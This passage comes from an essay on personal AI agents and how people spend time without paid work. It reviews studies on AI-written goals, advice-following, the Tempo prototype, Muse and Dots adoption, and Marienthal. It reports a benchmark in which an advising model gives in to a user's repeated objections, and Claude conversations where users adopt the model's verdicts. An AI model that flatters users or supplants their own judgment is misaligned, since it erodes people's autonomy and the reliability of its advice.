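Dorota's own goal might be to play something for her sister's birthday without stopping. The AI's version might have her practice for 25 minutes on four days a week and learn three beginner's pieces by the end of June. The AI's version is clearly better by the SMART criteria. Another AI model scored all 1,410 goals against the criteria, and human raters who scored 90 of them found a similar gap.

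| Average score | Own goals | AI-written goals | Size of the gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Ownership (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Importance (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of success (1 to 7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty (1 to 7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |

The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages measured in standard deviations. A *d* of 1.38 is very large for a psychology experiment. People's confidence of success also fell, even though they thought the AI's goals were easier. Chi and colleagues had expected the AI's clearer goals to make people at least as confident.

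Two weeks later, 332 of the participants returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete step toward two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. On average, the first group had acted on 1.95 of their three goals and the second on 1.43. The first group also remembered their goals more accurately, although the AI-written goals contained more numbers and deadlines.

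### Is ownership the reason?

Chi and colleagues think lost ownership explains these results. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect runs through an intermediate factor. Ownership accounted for between 84% and 108% of the gaps in the other ratings. A share above 100% means the gap would slightly reverse if ownership were equal. SMART quality accounted for none of the gap in commitment, importance or confidence.

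Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the questions overlap. One item on the ownership scale was "I feel like these are *my* goals", and the importance question was whether a goal "reflects what I truly want". People who disagree with one will usually disagree with the other, especially when they answer both within a few minutes.

The result for action is better evidence, since people rated their ownership two weeks before they reported what they had done. Ownership accounted for only 32% of the effect on action, and the estimate is imprecise. The experiment randomized who got the AI's goals but not how much ownership people felt, so some other difference between the goals could have lowered both ownership and action.

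The most likely explanation is that the AI-written goals suited people less well. GPT-5.2 had only what each person had written about the past year, whereas people who wrote their own goals could draw on everything they knew about themselves and choose something they had meant to do for months or had already begun. The SMART criteria don't measure whether a goal suits the person. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with more personal history might narrow the gap. Dorota's agent has two years of her messages, so its goals might suit her much better.

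Nobody yet knows how much of the loss would remain if the AI's goals fitted perfectly. Researchers could test this by adding a group whose own goals the AI only reworded. Another group could receive goals written by a friend, because people may feel less ownership of any goal someone else writes for them. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that the problem is specific to AI.

Chi and colleagues argue that the effort of retyping the AI's goals should have raised people's ownership of them, if it had any effect. That is possible, but copying someone else's sentences while a computer checks every word may also have felt like a punishment, which could have lowered ownership. Real users can also ask for a different goal or cut four practices a week to two. Chi and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI help with writing lowered ownership of the text by only about 0.21 standard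 deviations. If Dorota could argue with her agent, the loss of ownership would probably be between 0.21 and 1.38 standard deviations.

Everyone in the experiment either wrote three goals or received three, because they were being paid to take part. At home, many people would write none. The AI group still acted on nearly half of its goals, so AI-written goals might be much better than nothing for someone who wouldn't otherwise set any.

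### Who loses most, and for how long?

The AI's goals didn't affect everyone equally. Ownership ratings varied more than twice as much in the AI group as in the other group, so some people must have readily accepted their new goals. The loss was larger among people low in self-efficacy, who generally doubt that they can accomplish what they set out to do. Through its effect on ownership, AI authorship lowered commitment by about 1.57 points on the seven-point scale for people well below average in self-efficacy, compared with 1.01 points for people well above average.

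Chi and colleagues point out that people with low self-efficacy are the most likely to ask an AI for help. Earlier research supports this, though the experiment didn't test it because it assigned the AI's goals at random. Someone who has just lost a job she was good at may have low self-efficacy. If so, it may be a mistake for an agent to write her a complete plan because she seems unsure of herself, even if doing so looks kind.

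People can come to feel that a goal is their own even if someone else chose it, as when a child learns to love the school's spare violin. There was little sign of this after two weeks, when average ownership of the AI's goals was only 4.23. The gap in commitment narrowed slightly, because commitment fell by 0.41 points among people with their own goals and by 0.05 among people with AI-written goals. Chi and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to a floor effect, in which commitment to the AI's goals was already too low to fall much further. That isn't very convincing, because their commitment score of 4.5 is above the middle of the scale. It is unclear whether the two groups would continue to converge over a year.

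Ownership has a more basic limitation as a test of whether an agent is treating someone well. The feeling that a goal is one's own helps predict whether a person will act on it, but it is poor evidence of where the goal came from. Suppose Dorota's agent mentions the cello every few days until she writes the goal herself. She would probably give the goal a high ownership score and practice hard, but in Ji's terms, she might still be under the illusion of opting.

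### Helping people form their own goals

An agent could instead help Dorota work out a goal and leave the final wording to her. Chi and colleagues describe two 2026 studies by Schimpf and colleagues that tested this kind of help. In one, chatbots offered guidance, suggestions and feedback while people developed their own goals and "implementation intentions", which tie an action to a cue. For instance, Dorota might decide to carry the cello to the library once she has cleared the plates on Thursday. The chatbots improved people's goals and plans but did not make people more committed or more determined to act.

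In the other study, an AI coach helped people set career goals. After two weeks they had made more progress than people who got no support, but no more than people who had answered similar questions in writing. The coach made people feel more accountable to someone than the written questions did, but it didn't make their goals match their interests and values any better.

These results fit the idea that people should do the writing themselves, but they don't prove it, because no trial has yet compared finished goals with guided ones. A questionnaire also worked about as well as the AI coach, which somewhat weakens the case for AI coaches. The sense of accountability could still be valuable to Dorota, who no longer has drivers waiting for her. But a two-week study can't show whether a person would still feel accountable to software after two years, once they had discovered that it never gets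 annoyed.

### Most people say they follow the advice

People seem much readier to take an AI's advice than its goals. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative sample of 2,302 British residents. Participants talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

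By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the advice. They were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake, and even among people who had described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice. People were also more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This is encouraging for an agent that suggests something unexpected, although the trial didn't vary how surprising the advice was.

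Luettgau and colleagues also tested personalization by giving the model demographic details and earlier questionnaire answers for half of the people who discussed a personal question. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the model had far less information about these people than an agent would have about Dorota. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the four-point increase may be a lower bound. It could also be close to the limit, since people who ignore advice from a well-informed model may ignore it from anyone.

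The advice, even when personalized, did not make people happier than a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. Personalized advice led to slightly higher well-being than advice without personal details. Luettgau and colleagues think personalization probably offset the discomfort of discussing a problem and added no benefit of its own.

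The advice may still have been useful. Both groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. A twenty-minute conversation about a career problem might also take more than three weeks to improve someone's life. And participants reported their own behavior, which weakens the 75.6% figure in particular, because people can easily remember following advice they only meant to follow.

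The control group is more interesting for the question of who curates people's projects. Its members discussed hobbies with a chatbot that had no instructions to advise them. The chatbot still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and 59.5% of the group later said they had followed some of its advice. Those people reported a larger rise in well-being than the rest of the group, though they may have been more energetic to begin with. A chatbot appears able to influence what people do in their free time even when nobody designed it to or asked it to.

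These results differ from those of Chi and colleagues, whose participants acted on less than half of the AI's goals, but the two figures measure different things. A person has "followed advice" if she does one thing that came up in a conversation she helped to steer, whereas a goal requires repeated effort toward something she may not want. Dorota could easily follow a suggestion to attend one Thursday session, but practising scales for two winters would need the kind of commitment that people in the goals experiment lost.

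### When a wish conflicts with a goal

Dorota will eventually tell her agent that it is raining and she would rather stay in. The agent can remind her of the cello or agree that she has earned a rest. It may tend to agree, because its training relied partly on users' ratings.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, built GoalPref-Bench, a test with 250 invented situations in which a person's immediate preference gets in the way of a long-term goal. One copy of an AI model advised the person, while a second copy played the person and objected for ten rounds. A different model judged whether each of the adviser's replies still supported the goal.

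The odds that the advising model gave in rose by roughly 40% with each round. Giving it a short profile of the person made no difference, but it gave in considerably more often when the objections were deeply personal and drew on the person's experiences, feelings and family. This is a concern for personal agents because people usually argue with them in personal terms, as Dorota would by saying that her hands hurt and that she has had an awful week.

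The test probably exaggerates the problem, though. Its instructions told the advising model why pleasing the user would be tempting, including that users would be more satisfied and more likely to return. The simulated person was told to keep pushing for an easier way, which most people would tire of before the tenth round. The model, Qwen3 235B, dates from 2025, and newer ones may resist longer.

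Personal information had a better effect in another of Kelley and Riedl's tests, in which nine models answered 250 requests for personal advice, with and without a profile of the person asking. With the profile, most models were more likely to question how the person had framed the problem, though in gentler and more hesitant language. Kelley and Riedl suggest that personal details make a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and more compliant when it acts as a peer. But they count the goal test as a peer setting, even though its instructions told the model to help a client reach a goal, as an adviser would. The persistence of the objections may explain the difference better than the role does.

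The scoring also treats the long-term goal as the one that counts. That is reasonable in an invented scenario where the person "genuinely" wants the goal, but a real agent wouldn't have that information. If Dorota objects to the cello ten times in a month, she may be tired, or she may have found out she doesn't like it. An agent that never gave in would score perfectly on the test, but it would also cause the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe in their earlier paper.

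### Do personalized nudges wear off?

An agent that holds firm may still lose its influence if people get used to it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with exercise in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*. They used AI to put participants' faces on videos of fitter people doing wall-sits and crunches, so each person saw a fitter version of themselves before exercising. In a one-week study of 28 people, the videos produced faster gains in crunches than ordinary instructions. Motivational messages in a copy of the person's own voice had no reliable effect, and some people found them funny.

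He and colleagues then ran the video version for four weeks with 31 people, 18 of whom had taken part in the first study. In the final week, the video group's improvement since the first day was still about 31 percentage points greater than the control group's on wall-sits and 28 points greater on crunches. But most of the extra improvement came in the first two weeks, and both groups then progressed at a similar pace. Interest in the exercises peaked after five to seven days and then declined, which one participant blamed on the repetitive videos.

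He and colleagues believe that people gradually adopted the figure in the video as a personal standard, so it kept motivating them after the novelty wore off. If they are right, an agent could help someone start and then step back. The interviews offer some support for this explanation. But the video group kept watching every day, so the study can't distinguish a lasting change from the continuing effect of the daily videos. Only 15 of the 31 participants remained at the end, and the researchers had chosen all the exercises.

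Other evidence suggests that many people would stop using such a system. He and colleagues cite a ten-month study of an activity tracker in which only 38% of participants continued after the first week. People might keep using an agent, however, because they need it for other reasons. Dorota, for example, could lose all interest in its remarks about the cello and still need it to move her physiotherapy appointment.

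### From weeks to years

The fitness results suggest that an agent's influence would fade with time, while the formal models suggest that it could build up. Short trials can't show which would happen. If using an agent lowered well-being by 0.03 standard deviations a year, a one-year trial with 1,000 people in each of two groups would probably not detect the effect, because a trial of that size usually misses differences smaller than about 0.09. If the losses accumulated, they would reach 0.3 after ten years, which most researchers would consider worth knowing about. A small yearly benefit would be just as hard to detect.

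Tastes may also change too slowly for these methods. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* notes that companies usually test recommendations over weeks or months, but people's tastes develop over ten or twenty years. Knight, the researcher whose work it describes, therefore used a mathematical model instead of recruiting participants.

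Short trials have the advantage of leaving little time for people to change what they want from life. The advice experiment involved only a single conversation, so adaptive preferences are unlikely to have distorted participants' answers about well-being. A longer trial would measure more of what matters, but those answers would be less reliable.

The people in these experiments received one article, one conversation or three goals, and then went back to their friends, their phones and in many cases their jobs. If GPT-4o gave someone poor advice about a hobby, a colleague could tell them so the next day. The experiments measured the effect of adding one influence to many others, and that effect might be very different if most of the others were gone.

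In a better trial, researchers could offer personal agents to several thousand people without jobs, with a random half starting immediately and the rest waiting two years. Keeping the second group waiting would be difficult once agents were cheap and all their neighbors had one. The neighbors' agents could also affect the people still waiting, since a group like Dorota's on Thursdays might exist only because other members' agents had sent them there.

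Such a trial would also need to measure what else people might have considered doing. These experiments recorded how people responded to the suggestions they got, but not the alternatives. Researchers could ask both groups every few months to list everything they had thought of doing, and compare the lists with what was available nearby. If the people with agents had shorter lists, or lists that grew more alike, researchers would see this well before anyone felt dissatisfied.

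## Agents already in use: prototypes, products and usage records

The personal agents that companies offered in late 2026 could have rented Dorota's cello and moved her physiotherapy appointment, but they probably wouldn't have suggested the cello. Their makers advertise them for errands and for goals that people already have. The software that comes closest to working out what someone wants from life is a research prototype that ran on 14 people's laptops for a week. There are also records of how people use ordinary chatbots, and measurements of how much AI models' ideas resemble one another, which matters if a whole town is asking AI for something to do.

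### From screenshots to life goals

The prototype is Tempo, which Stanford University researchers describe in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*. It takes screenshots of a person's computer and sorts what they show into four levels:

- An *operation* is one thing that happens on the screen, such as a search or a scroll.
- An *action* is a run of operations with a single purpose. Someone who messages a friend about football, searches for Gareth Bale's retirement and then reads his biography is doing one thing in three apps.
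- An *activity* is a recurring pattern of actions with a shared motive.
- A *striving* is a long-term pursuit that several activities serve. The term comes from the psychologist Robert Emmons.

An AI model builds each level from the one below. At the top level it also reviews its first draft, merging overlapping strivings and splitting ones that are too broad.

The paper's first author tried out Tempo. Over several days they watched classical music on YouTube, ordered food, looked into health-monitoring services and followed election news in their messages. Tempo grouped these activities as managing homesickness and cultural identity. It then inferred a striving to preserve that identity and stay close to family while living abroad. This inference goes well beyond the recorded activities, though it may well be right.

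The same evidence often fits several goals. Suppose Tempo had run on Dorota's laptop in the week she rented the cello, and had captured a price list, the library's opening hours and three messages to her sister. She might be trying to become a musician, to stay close to her sister, or to fill the days since she lost her job, and more screenshots of the same kind wouldn't show which.

Users therefore help Tempo twice. Before it starts, they answer twelve questions about their roles, routines, stresses and priorities, but they don't have to name any goals. Afterward, they can rewrite, delete or merge strivings, or move an activity from one striving to another. Tempo never changes these edits by itself.

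This rule gives people the final say about how the software describes them, but it could also cause mild lock-in. If Dorota changed a striving to "learning the cello" and then gave up in March without telling the software, it would keep interpreting her behavior as part of learning the cello. The Stanford researchers suggest occasionally asking people to review old strivings, which seems essential for an agent that someone keeps for ten years.

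### What 14 people made of their inferred goals

The researchers recruited 19 people, mostly by word of mouth, and 14 produced enough data. Tempo ran on their MacBooks for a week without showing them its conclusions. The participants then came to a lab and rated each striving from −3 to +3. The average accuracy score was 1.25, and 80% of the strivings scored at least 1. This is a good result from very little evidence, since the median participant had supplied about 1,500 usable screenshots, or roughly three hours of active screen time. One participant said the strivings felt "delivered from someone who knew me."

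The researchers also ran two reduced versions of Tempo on the same screenshots to find out which parts of the design mattered. One lacked the answers to the twelve questions. The other lacked both those answers and the intermediate levels, so it inferred strivings directly from the screenshots.

| | Full Tempo | No answers | No answers or levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strivings scoring at least 1 for accuracy | 80% | 79% | 79% |
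| "Reflects what matters to me, not just what I happened to do" (average) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Strivings per person (average) | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |

Accuracy was nearly identical in all three versions, so neither the questions nor the levels explain the 80%. The questions did help individual strivings match people's priorities. With the questions, 87% of strivings scored at least 1 on that measure, compared with 73% without them. The levels made the set of strivings as a whole more representative of a person's life. For a student building a video game, the most reduced version inferred that he was refining how the game's impacts felt, while full Tempo inferred that he wanted a professional identity outside his courses.

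The middle row of the table matters most for an agent that suggests projects, and full Tempo scored only 0.57 there, barely above neutral. With 14 people, the difference between 0.57 and 0.79 could easily be chance. Tempo was good at describing what people had been doing but only slightly successful at finding what mattered to them. Feeds have the same weakness, although Tempo was at least designed to overcome it.

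One reason is that the software could record only what was on the screen. Work was overrepresented, while participants said relationships, health and other things central to their lives hardly appeared. This would be a serious problem for Dorota, because the software would take hundreds of screenshots during an hour of varnish videos and none of an hour of cello practice.

The ratings may also be too generous. Several participants accepted strivings without checking the evidence because they liked how the strivings described them. The paper mentions the Barnum effect, people's tendency to see themselves in descriptions vague enough to fit almost anyone. One participant was amazed to read about their "sense of purpose through civic contribution", a phrase that would flatter many people. The study compared Tempo only with reduced versions of itself. A tougher test would mix in strivings inferred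 from a stranger's laptop and see whether participants rejected them.

Being watched also changed some participants' behavior. One worked harder than usual, another resisted distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp for the week. Tempo may therefore have recorded how they wanted to behave rather than how they usually did. This would make its records less accurate, but that might be less of a problem for an agent designed to follow people's considered preferences. A few participants said they became less aware of the software as the week went on.

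When Tempo got a striving wrong, people didn't always know what the right one was. One participant wanted it to offer a few alternatives. The request is reasonable and the researchers favor it, but it could also lead an agent from describing people's aims to supplying them. Someone who picks an aim from a list could be under Ji's illusion of opting, and the goals experiment by Chi and colleagues suggests that they might also do less to pursue it.

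Showing people the reasoning seems to help. In the lab, participants edited strivings in one interface that displayed the levels and another that displayed only screenshots. Thirteen of the 14 found the first sufficiently transparent, compared with six for the second. The difference is large, though some of it could be because the interfaces contained different strivings. An agent that suggested the cello could show Dorota the message to her sister and let her say that she had been joking.

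A profile like this could also be valuable to other people. The researchers warn that someone could tamper with what the software concludes a person is working toward, and they cite earlier research in which spam email changed part of a user's profile. Without hacking Dorota's agent, a kitchen company might be able to email her repeatedly until her profile said she wanted new cabinets.

The Stanford researchers also built a coaching prototype that uses the profile. When the first author tried it before a deadline, it pointed out that time for close relationships was shrinking and suggested a 15-minute call to someone back home before the usual late-night food order. This seems like the right kind of suggestion, because it served a value the person already held and encouraged contact with someone else. But the only reported user helped build the prototype, and the week-long trial didn't test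 whether such suggestions improve anyone's life.

### Do the products propose pursuits or run errands?

Meta's Muse can read whatever its user connects to it. Users can let it read their email without letting it send any, and it asks before it sends a message or buys something. A separate program, Sentinel, has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet. Users can see a full list of what Muse has done and plans to do, and can tell it to forget things. Meta also advertises that Muse makes suggestions unprompted and can act on a detail that someone mentioned only once, which would include Dorota's message about the cello.

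OpenAI launched its competing agents, Dots, three weeks after Muse. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and can monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete next steps. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, adds that a Dot learns its user's preferences and way of thinking. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots from its most expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus.

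Google has a competing agent, Gemini Spark. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers. It keeps its memory in text files that its owner can open and edit, and it checks at regular intervals whether anything needs doing. This is close to Lazar's hope that people would run agents under their own control. But most owners connect OpenClaw to a company's AI model over the internet, so they control it only partly.

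The makers' examples are the best available guide to what they expect these agents to do. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a higher internet bill, claims a refund on a television that has dropped in price, watches for suitable apartments, rearranges shifts at a volunteer event and builds a website for a side business. Meta's examples include selling a car, lowering a bill, adjusting a training plan and turning a saved recipe video into a shopping list.

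In all of these examples, as in Zuckerberg's second letter, the user already has the chore or pursuit. None of the agents proposes a hobby its user had never considered or introduces anyone to a club. The volunteer event comes closest to involving a community, but the user is already organizing it. Meta's marketing, quoted in The National (2026), describes Muse as "always working with your goals and suggesting ideas", and the goals do seem to be the user's own. OpenAI's launch announcement says that bold projects people had no time or support for will start to feel achievable, but these are also projects people had already thought of.

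The products mostly run errands and help with existing projects. This is limited evidence about the future, because advertisements show what companies think will sell. People can easily believe that an agent will save them $300 on a television, but many would be put off by a promise to find them something to live for. Muse already has the features it would need to suggest pursuits, and a user could ask it today for something to do this year. Whether the agent raises the subject first is a design decision that a company could reverse in an ordinary update.

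One reporter's experience, though only an anecdote, shows why unprompted suggestions might catch on. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, says she had been one of the biggest skeptics about agents. She tapped the Dots tab on her phone at random and set one up. Without typing anything further, she began receiving notifications with observations that "have honestly amazed me." She didn't have to start from the blank screen that Benedict Evans complained about. She doesn't say what the observations were, so they may all have been about bills and meetings.

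### How many people keep using them?

The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that people downloaded Muse 10.9 million times in its first 40 days, including 10.2 million times in the United States, according to Ammon News' *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026). Only 11 other apps had reached 10 million American downloads so fast. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that Meta devoted an estimated 39% of its October advertising spending to the app. The downloads show that Meta can get people to try an agent.

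Retention, the share of people who still use an app some time after installing it, is more informative. For Muse in the United States it was 30% after seven days and 23% after 14, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for competing AI apps. The lead is respectable, particularly because heavy advertising tends to attract people who are only curious, but about three in four people had stopped opening the app within two weeks. Some of them may have kept talking to Muse through WhatsApp, which the app's figures probably don't include.

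Twenty-three percent of 10.2 million downloads is about 2.3 million people, which roughly agrees with Sensor Tower's estimate of 2.5 million daily users on October 16. If nearly all of these users were American adults, about one American adult in a hundred was using Muse on a given day. That is a large number for a six-week-old product, but far too small to show that agents are replacing feeds, since Meta's older apps had 3.6 billion daily users.

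Figures from inside Meta are harder to interpret. On October 1, Hutchinson (2026) reported that Meta's Muse app had passed five million downloads and three million weekly users. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* explains that the three million were people who gave Muse at least one instruction a week, and that more than four million used it in some way. About a million people a week therefore used it without giving it an instruction. They may have been reading its suggestions, which would be the first sign of people letting an agent take the lead, or they may just have opened and closed the app.

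These figures all measure engagement, so they can't show whether anyone took up a pursuit because of Muse or was glad of it. A company could ask users after a year what new pursuits they had, and who or what had suggested them.

### Planning a life with a chatbot

Some people already bring long-term plans to ordinary chatbots. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, interviewed 14 people, aged from 20 to over 80, while they planned something with ChatGPT in sessions of about two hours. Typical aims were going back to study, starting a career and living more healthily. Participants could write their own prompts or fill in templates for requesting a plan, then more detail on one part, and then a revision to suit a preference.

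The participants valued ChatGPT for breaking a large aim into steps, offering ideas and keeping them motivated. It also helped when they were unsure where to begin or whether their aim was feasible. But they found many of its plans generic or idealized, and had to adapt them and check whether the advice was credible and suited their circumstances. Overconfident advice could make them less sure than before. They wanted a system that would admit a plan might fail, which is close to what Ji means by existential honesty.

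Wang and Liu had switched off ChatGPT's memory, so generic plans were to be expected. An agent that had read two years of Dorota's email would take her physiotherapy into account and wouldn't propose practicing on Tuesday mornings. It would not necessarily be more likely to tell her that most people in her position give up. The sessions also show little about what people do on their own, since a researcher helped choose the topic and some participants used the researcher's templates. The study was about planning, so it can't show whether anyone carried out their plan.

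### When people hand over their judgment

The best evidence on large-scale, unprompted use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026) by Sharma and colleagues, which also supplied the criteria for telling genuine learning from takeover. They analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, using an AI model to classify them so that researchers didn't have to read them. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. This explains how they got the data and is also a reason for some caution.

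They looked for conversations that could leave people less in control of their lives by leading them to believe something false, adopt a value judgment that wasn't really theirs, or act against their own values. Severe cases of the first kind occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of the second in about 1 in 2,100, and of the third in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70.

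The second and third kinds matter most for a personal agent. In some conversations, people asked Claude to judge a partner's character and accepted its answer. In others, they had it write an emotional message and apparently sent it word for word. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, a category that would include advice about how to spend a free year.

These rates are low, but they are per conversation. If Dorota talked to her agent ten times a week for ten years, she would have 5,200 conversations. At a rate of 1 in 2,100, she could expect two or three with a severe risk of distorting her values. The true number would probably be zero for most people and much higher for a few, since someone who is lonely or in a crisis is more likely to ask a machine what to think. The classifier measured the potential for harm, and usually couldn't show whether harm followed.

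People tended to rate the risky conversations more favorably than ordinary ones. But when there were signs that someone had acted on the AI's judgment or sent a message it had written, the ratings were lower than usual, and some people said they should have trusted their instincts. An agent trained on what people thought after acting might therefore learn to give fewer verdicts than one trained on immediate ratings.

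The study's criteria don't detect when an agent narrows the range of activities it suggests across a town. Suppose Dorota asks what she could do on Thursdays and the agent accurately describes the library cello group. The conversation would count as harmless even if the agent gave everyone in town the same answer and never mentioned the eels. This narrowing is visible only when someone compares answers across many people.

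### If everyone gets the same suggestion

Comparisons across AI models have found a lot of repetition. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions of the sort people ask chatbots, and had dozens of models answer a selection of them repeatedly. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the metaphors described time as either a river or a weaver.

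They measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculating how close the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different companies' models typically scored between 0.71 and 0.82. Any two answers to the same question will be fairly close, so these scores don't mean the answers were 71% to 82% identical. But the models resembled each other far more than one would expect of separate advisers.

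People who use the models also produce repetitive ideas. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, analyzed an experiment in which people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT each came up with the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle" independently. People who worked without it had much more varied ideas.

Neither result is about hobbies, and both involve models from 2025 or earlier that had no information about the person asking. A personal agent starts from someone's messages, so its suggestions to Dorota and to her neighbor Marek should differ more than two metaphors about time, though how much more is an open question. Tempo's results suggest that personal information makes inferences fit better, but if two people in their forties have lost office jobs and each mentions music once, their agents may well reason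 alike. Researchers could test this by giving several agents the profiles of a few hundred people in one town and counting how many different activities the agents propose.

Asking a second agent would be a weaker safeguard if the models were alike. If Muse and a Dot tend to produce the same ideas, their agreement on the cello is little better evidence than the same answer from one of them twice. Dorota's sister and the library noticeboard are useful because they don't share the agent's tendencies.

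For clubs, though, it would help if agents made somewhat similar suggestions, because a club needs several people to want the same thing on the same evening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in Dorota's town have free time, and there are 200 possible groups, each needing eight members to survive. If agents spread people across the groups at random, each group would get five on average. Only about 27 groups would reach eight members, and they would contain about 240 people. The other 760 would find too few people at their group and probably not go back. If the agents all favored the same 40 groups, each would get about 25 people, and almost everyone would have a club.

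In this example, 40 clubs survive instead of 27 when the agents' suggestions are more similar. The benefit disappears if the suggestions become too similar. If all the agents recommended the choir and the cello group, those two groups would have to take 500 people each, and the town wouldn't have enough cellos. Which 40 groups the agents favor also matters. If they preferred whatever most people had enjoyed before, they would be unlikely to choose an eel count that needs eight volunteers in January.

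Coordinated agents could do better than either extreme by sending eight people to each of 125 groups, including some unusual ones. That would keep many more pursuits going than chance or fashion would. No feed does this, and a noticeboard can't. But Dorota's agent would then be recommending the eel count partly because the group was one person short, and she might want to know that before she committed to it.

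## How people live without paid work, and what they say they want

An agent that gets Dorota to a club on a Thursday has helped her only if she would otherwise have spent the evening on something worse. To judge a curator, we therefore need to know what people do with their free time without one. No country has stopped organizing life around jobs, but researchers have studied unemployed people, people who received cash with no conditions, retirees and lottery winners. Each group shares part of Dorota's situation. For example, unemployed people have her free days but not her dividend, while most cash recipients have extra money but still go to work.

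### A village that lost its factory

The best-known and bleakest study is *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, which describes an Austrian village whose textile factory closed in 1929. When the research team arrived about two years later, three-quarters of the families depended on unemployment payments, and incomes averaged a quarter of normal wages.

The villagers had far more time than before but did less with it. Between 1929 and 1931, loans from the workers' library fell by 49%, although the library had stopped charging and acquired more books. From 1927 to 1931, the athletic club lost 52% of its members and the glee club 62%, even though both had cut their fees to almost nothing for the unemployed. The glee club shrank partly because office staff moved away. A society that helped families pay for cremations, however, grew by 19%.

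The researchers also asked men to write down what they had done, hour by hour. One 33-year-old remembered waking his sons and fetching wood, but for the last hours before lunch he wrote only, "In the meantime midday comes around." The team gave up on the hourly entries and sorted each half-day by its main activity.

| Main activity of 100 unemployed men | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Idleness (sitting at home, walking, standing in the street) | 35 | 41 |
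| Inactivity and small household jobs | 31 | 21 |
| Workmen's Club (cards, chess, talk) | 14 | 16 |
| Larger household jobs | 12 | 15 |
| Looking after children | 6 | 5 |
| Radio, handicrafts and similar | 2 | 2 |

The last row comes closest to a project, and it covers two men in a hundred. The women's days were different. Housework was the main morning activity for 75 women in a hundred, and Jahoda and colleagues called them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed." Many had worked at the factory and wanted to go back, and not only for the wages. One said that "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive." An agent that assumed everyone without a job had nothing to do would have misjudged these women, who had plenty to do but missed the company.

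The team tried to help by bringing in a sports doctor for the teenage boys and organizing a gym course for the girls, but most of the teenagers never came. This is the most discouraging result for anyone designing a curator. The activities were nearby and suited to the teenagers' age, so a good suggestion was clearly not enough.

Poverty could explain much of this. Some children stayed home from school because they had no shoes. The families the researchers classed as "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month per person, adjusted for household makeup, while the "apathetic" ones had 19. The study therefore can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money, and Dorota has lost only her work. About sixty people had also left to look for work elsewhere, and they were probably the more energetic ones.

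Some clubs also showed signs of recovery. The theater club put on four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, and the soccer and wrestling clubs closed but started again a year later. *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) argues that admirers of the study have largely overlooked its political origins. Researchers who hoped for politically active workers may have been quick to see a slow life as empty. Their "idleness" category includes going for a walk, which many people would consider a good use of time.

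Nearly everyone in Marienthal lost their work together, so it does resemble a post-labor world in a way that modern unemployment doesn't. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that where only some people lose their jobs, they despair at a higher income, because they compare themselves with those around them. That is mildly good news for Dorota, whose neighbors also live on the dividend.

### Where the extra hours go now

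Modern researchers use time diaries, in which people record how they spent the previous day. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Do Prime-Age 'NILF' Men Do All Day?* uses American diaries to describe working-age men who neither have a job nor are looking for one. They spend almost seven and a half hours a day on socializing, relaxing and leisure, nearly four hours more than men with jobs. The article presents them as a warning against basic income and says many spend their days in front of screens. But some of these men are out of work because they are ill, and few have a secure income of their own, so their days are weak evidence of how a healthy person with a dividend would live.

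Figures for younger men are more useful, since fewer of them are ill. *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar, Bils and colleagues, 2020) analyzed diaries from American men aged 21 to 30, excluding most full-time students.

| Hours per week, men aged 21–30, 2014–17 | With a job | Without a job |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational computing, including video games | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| Socializing | 7.7 | 6.8 |
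| Other leisure, such as reading, exercise, music and hobbies | 7.8 | 9.5 |

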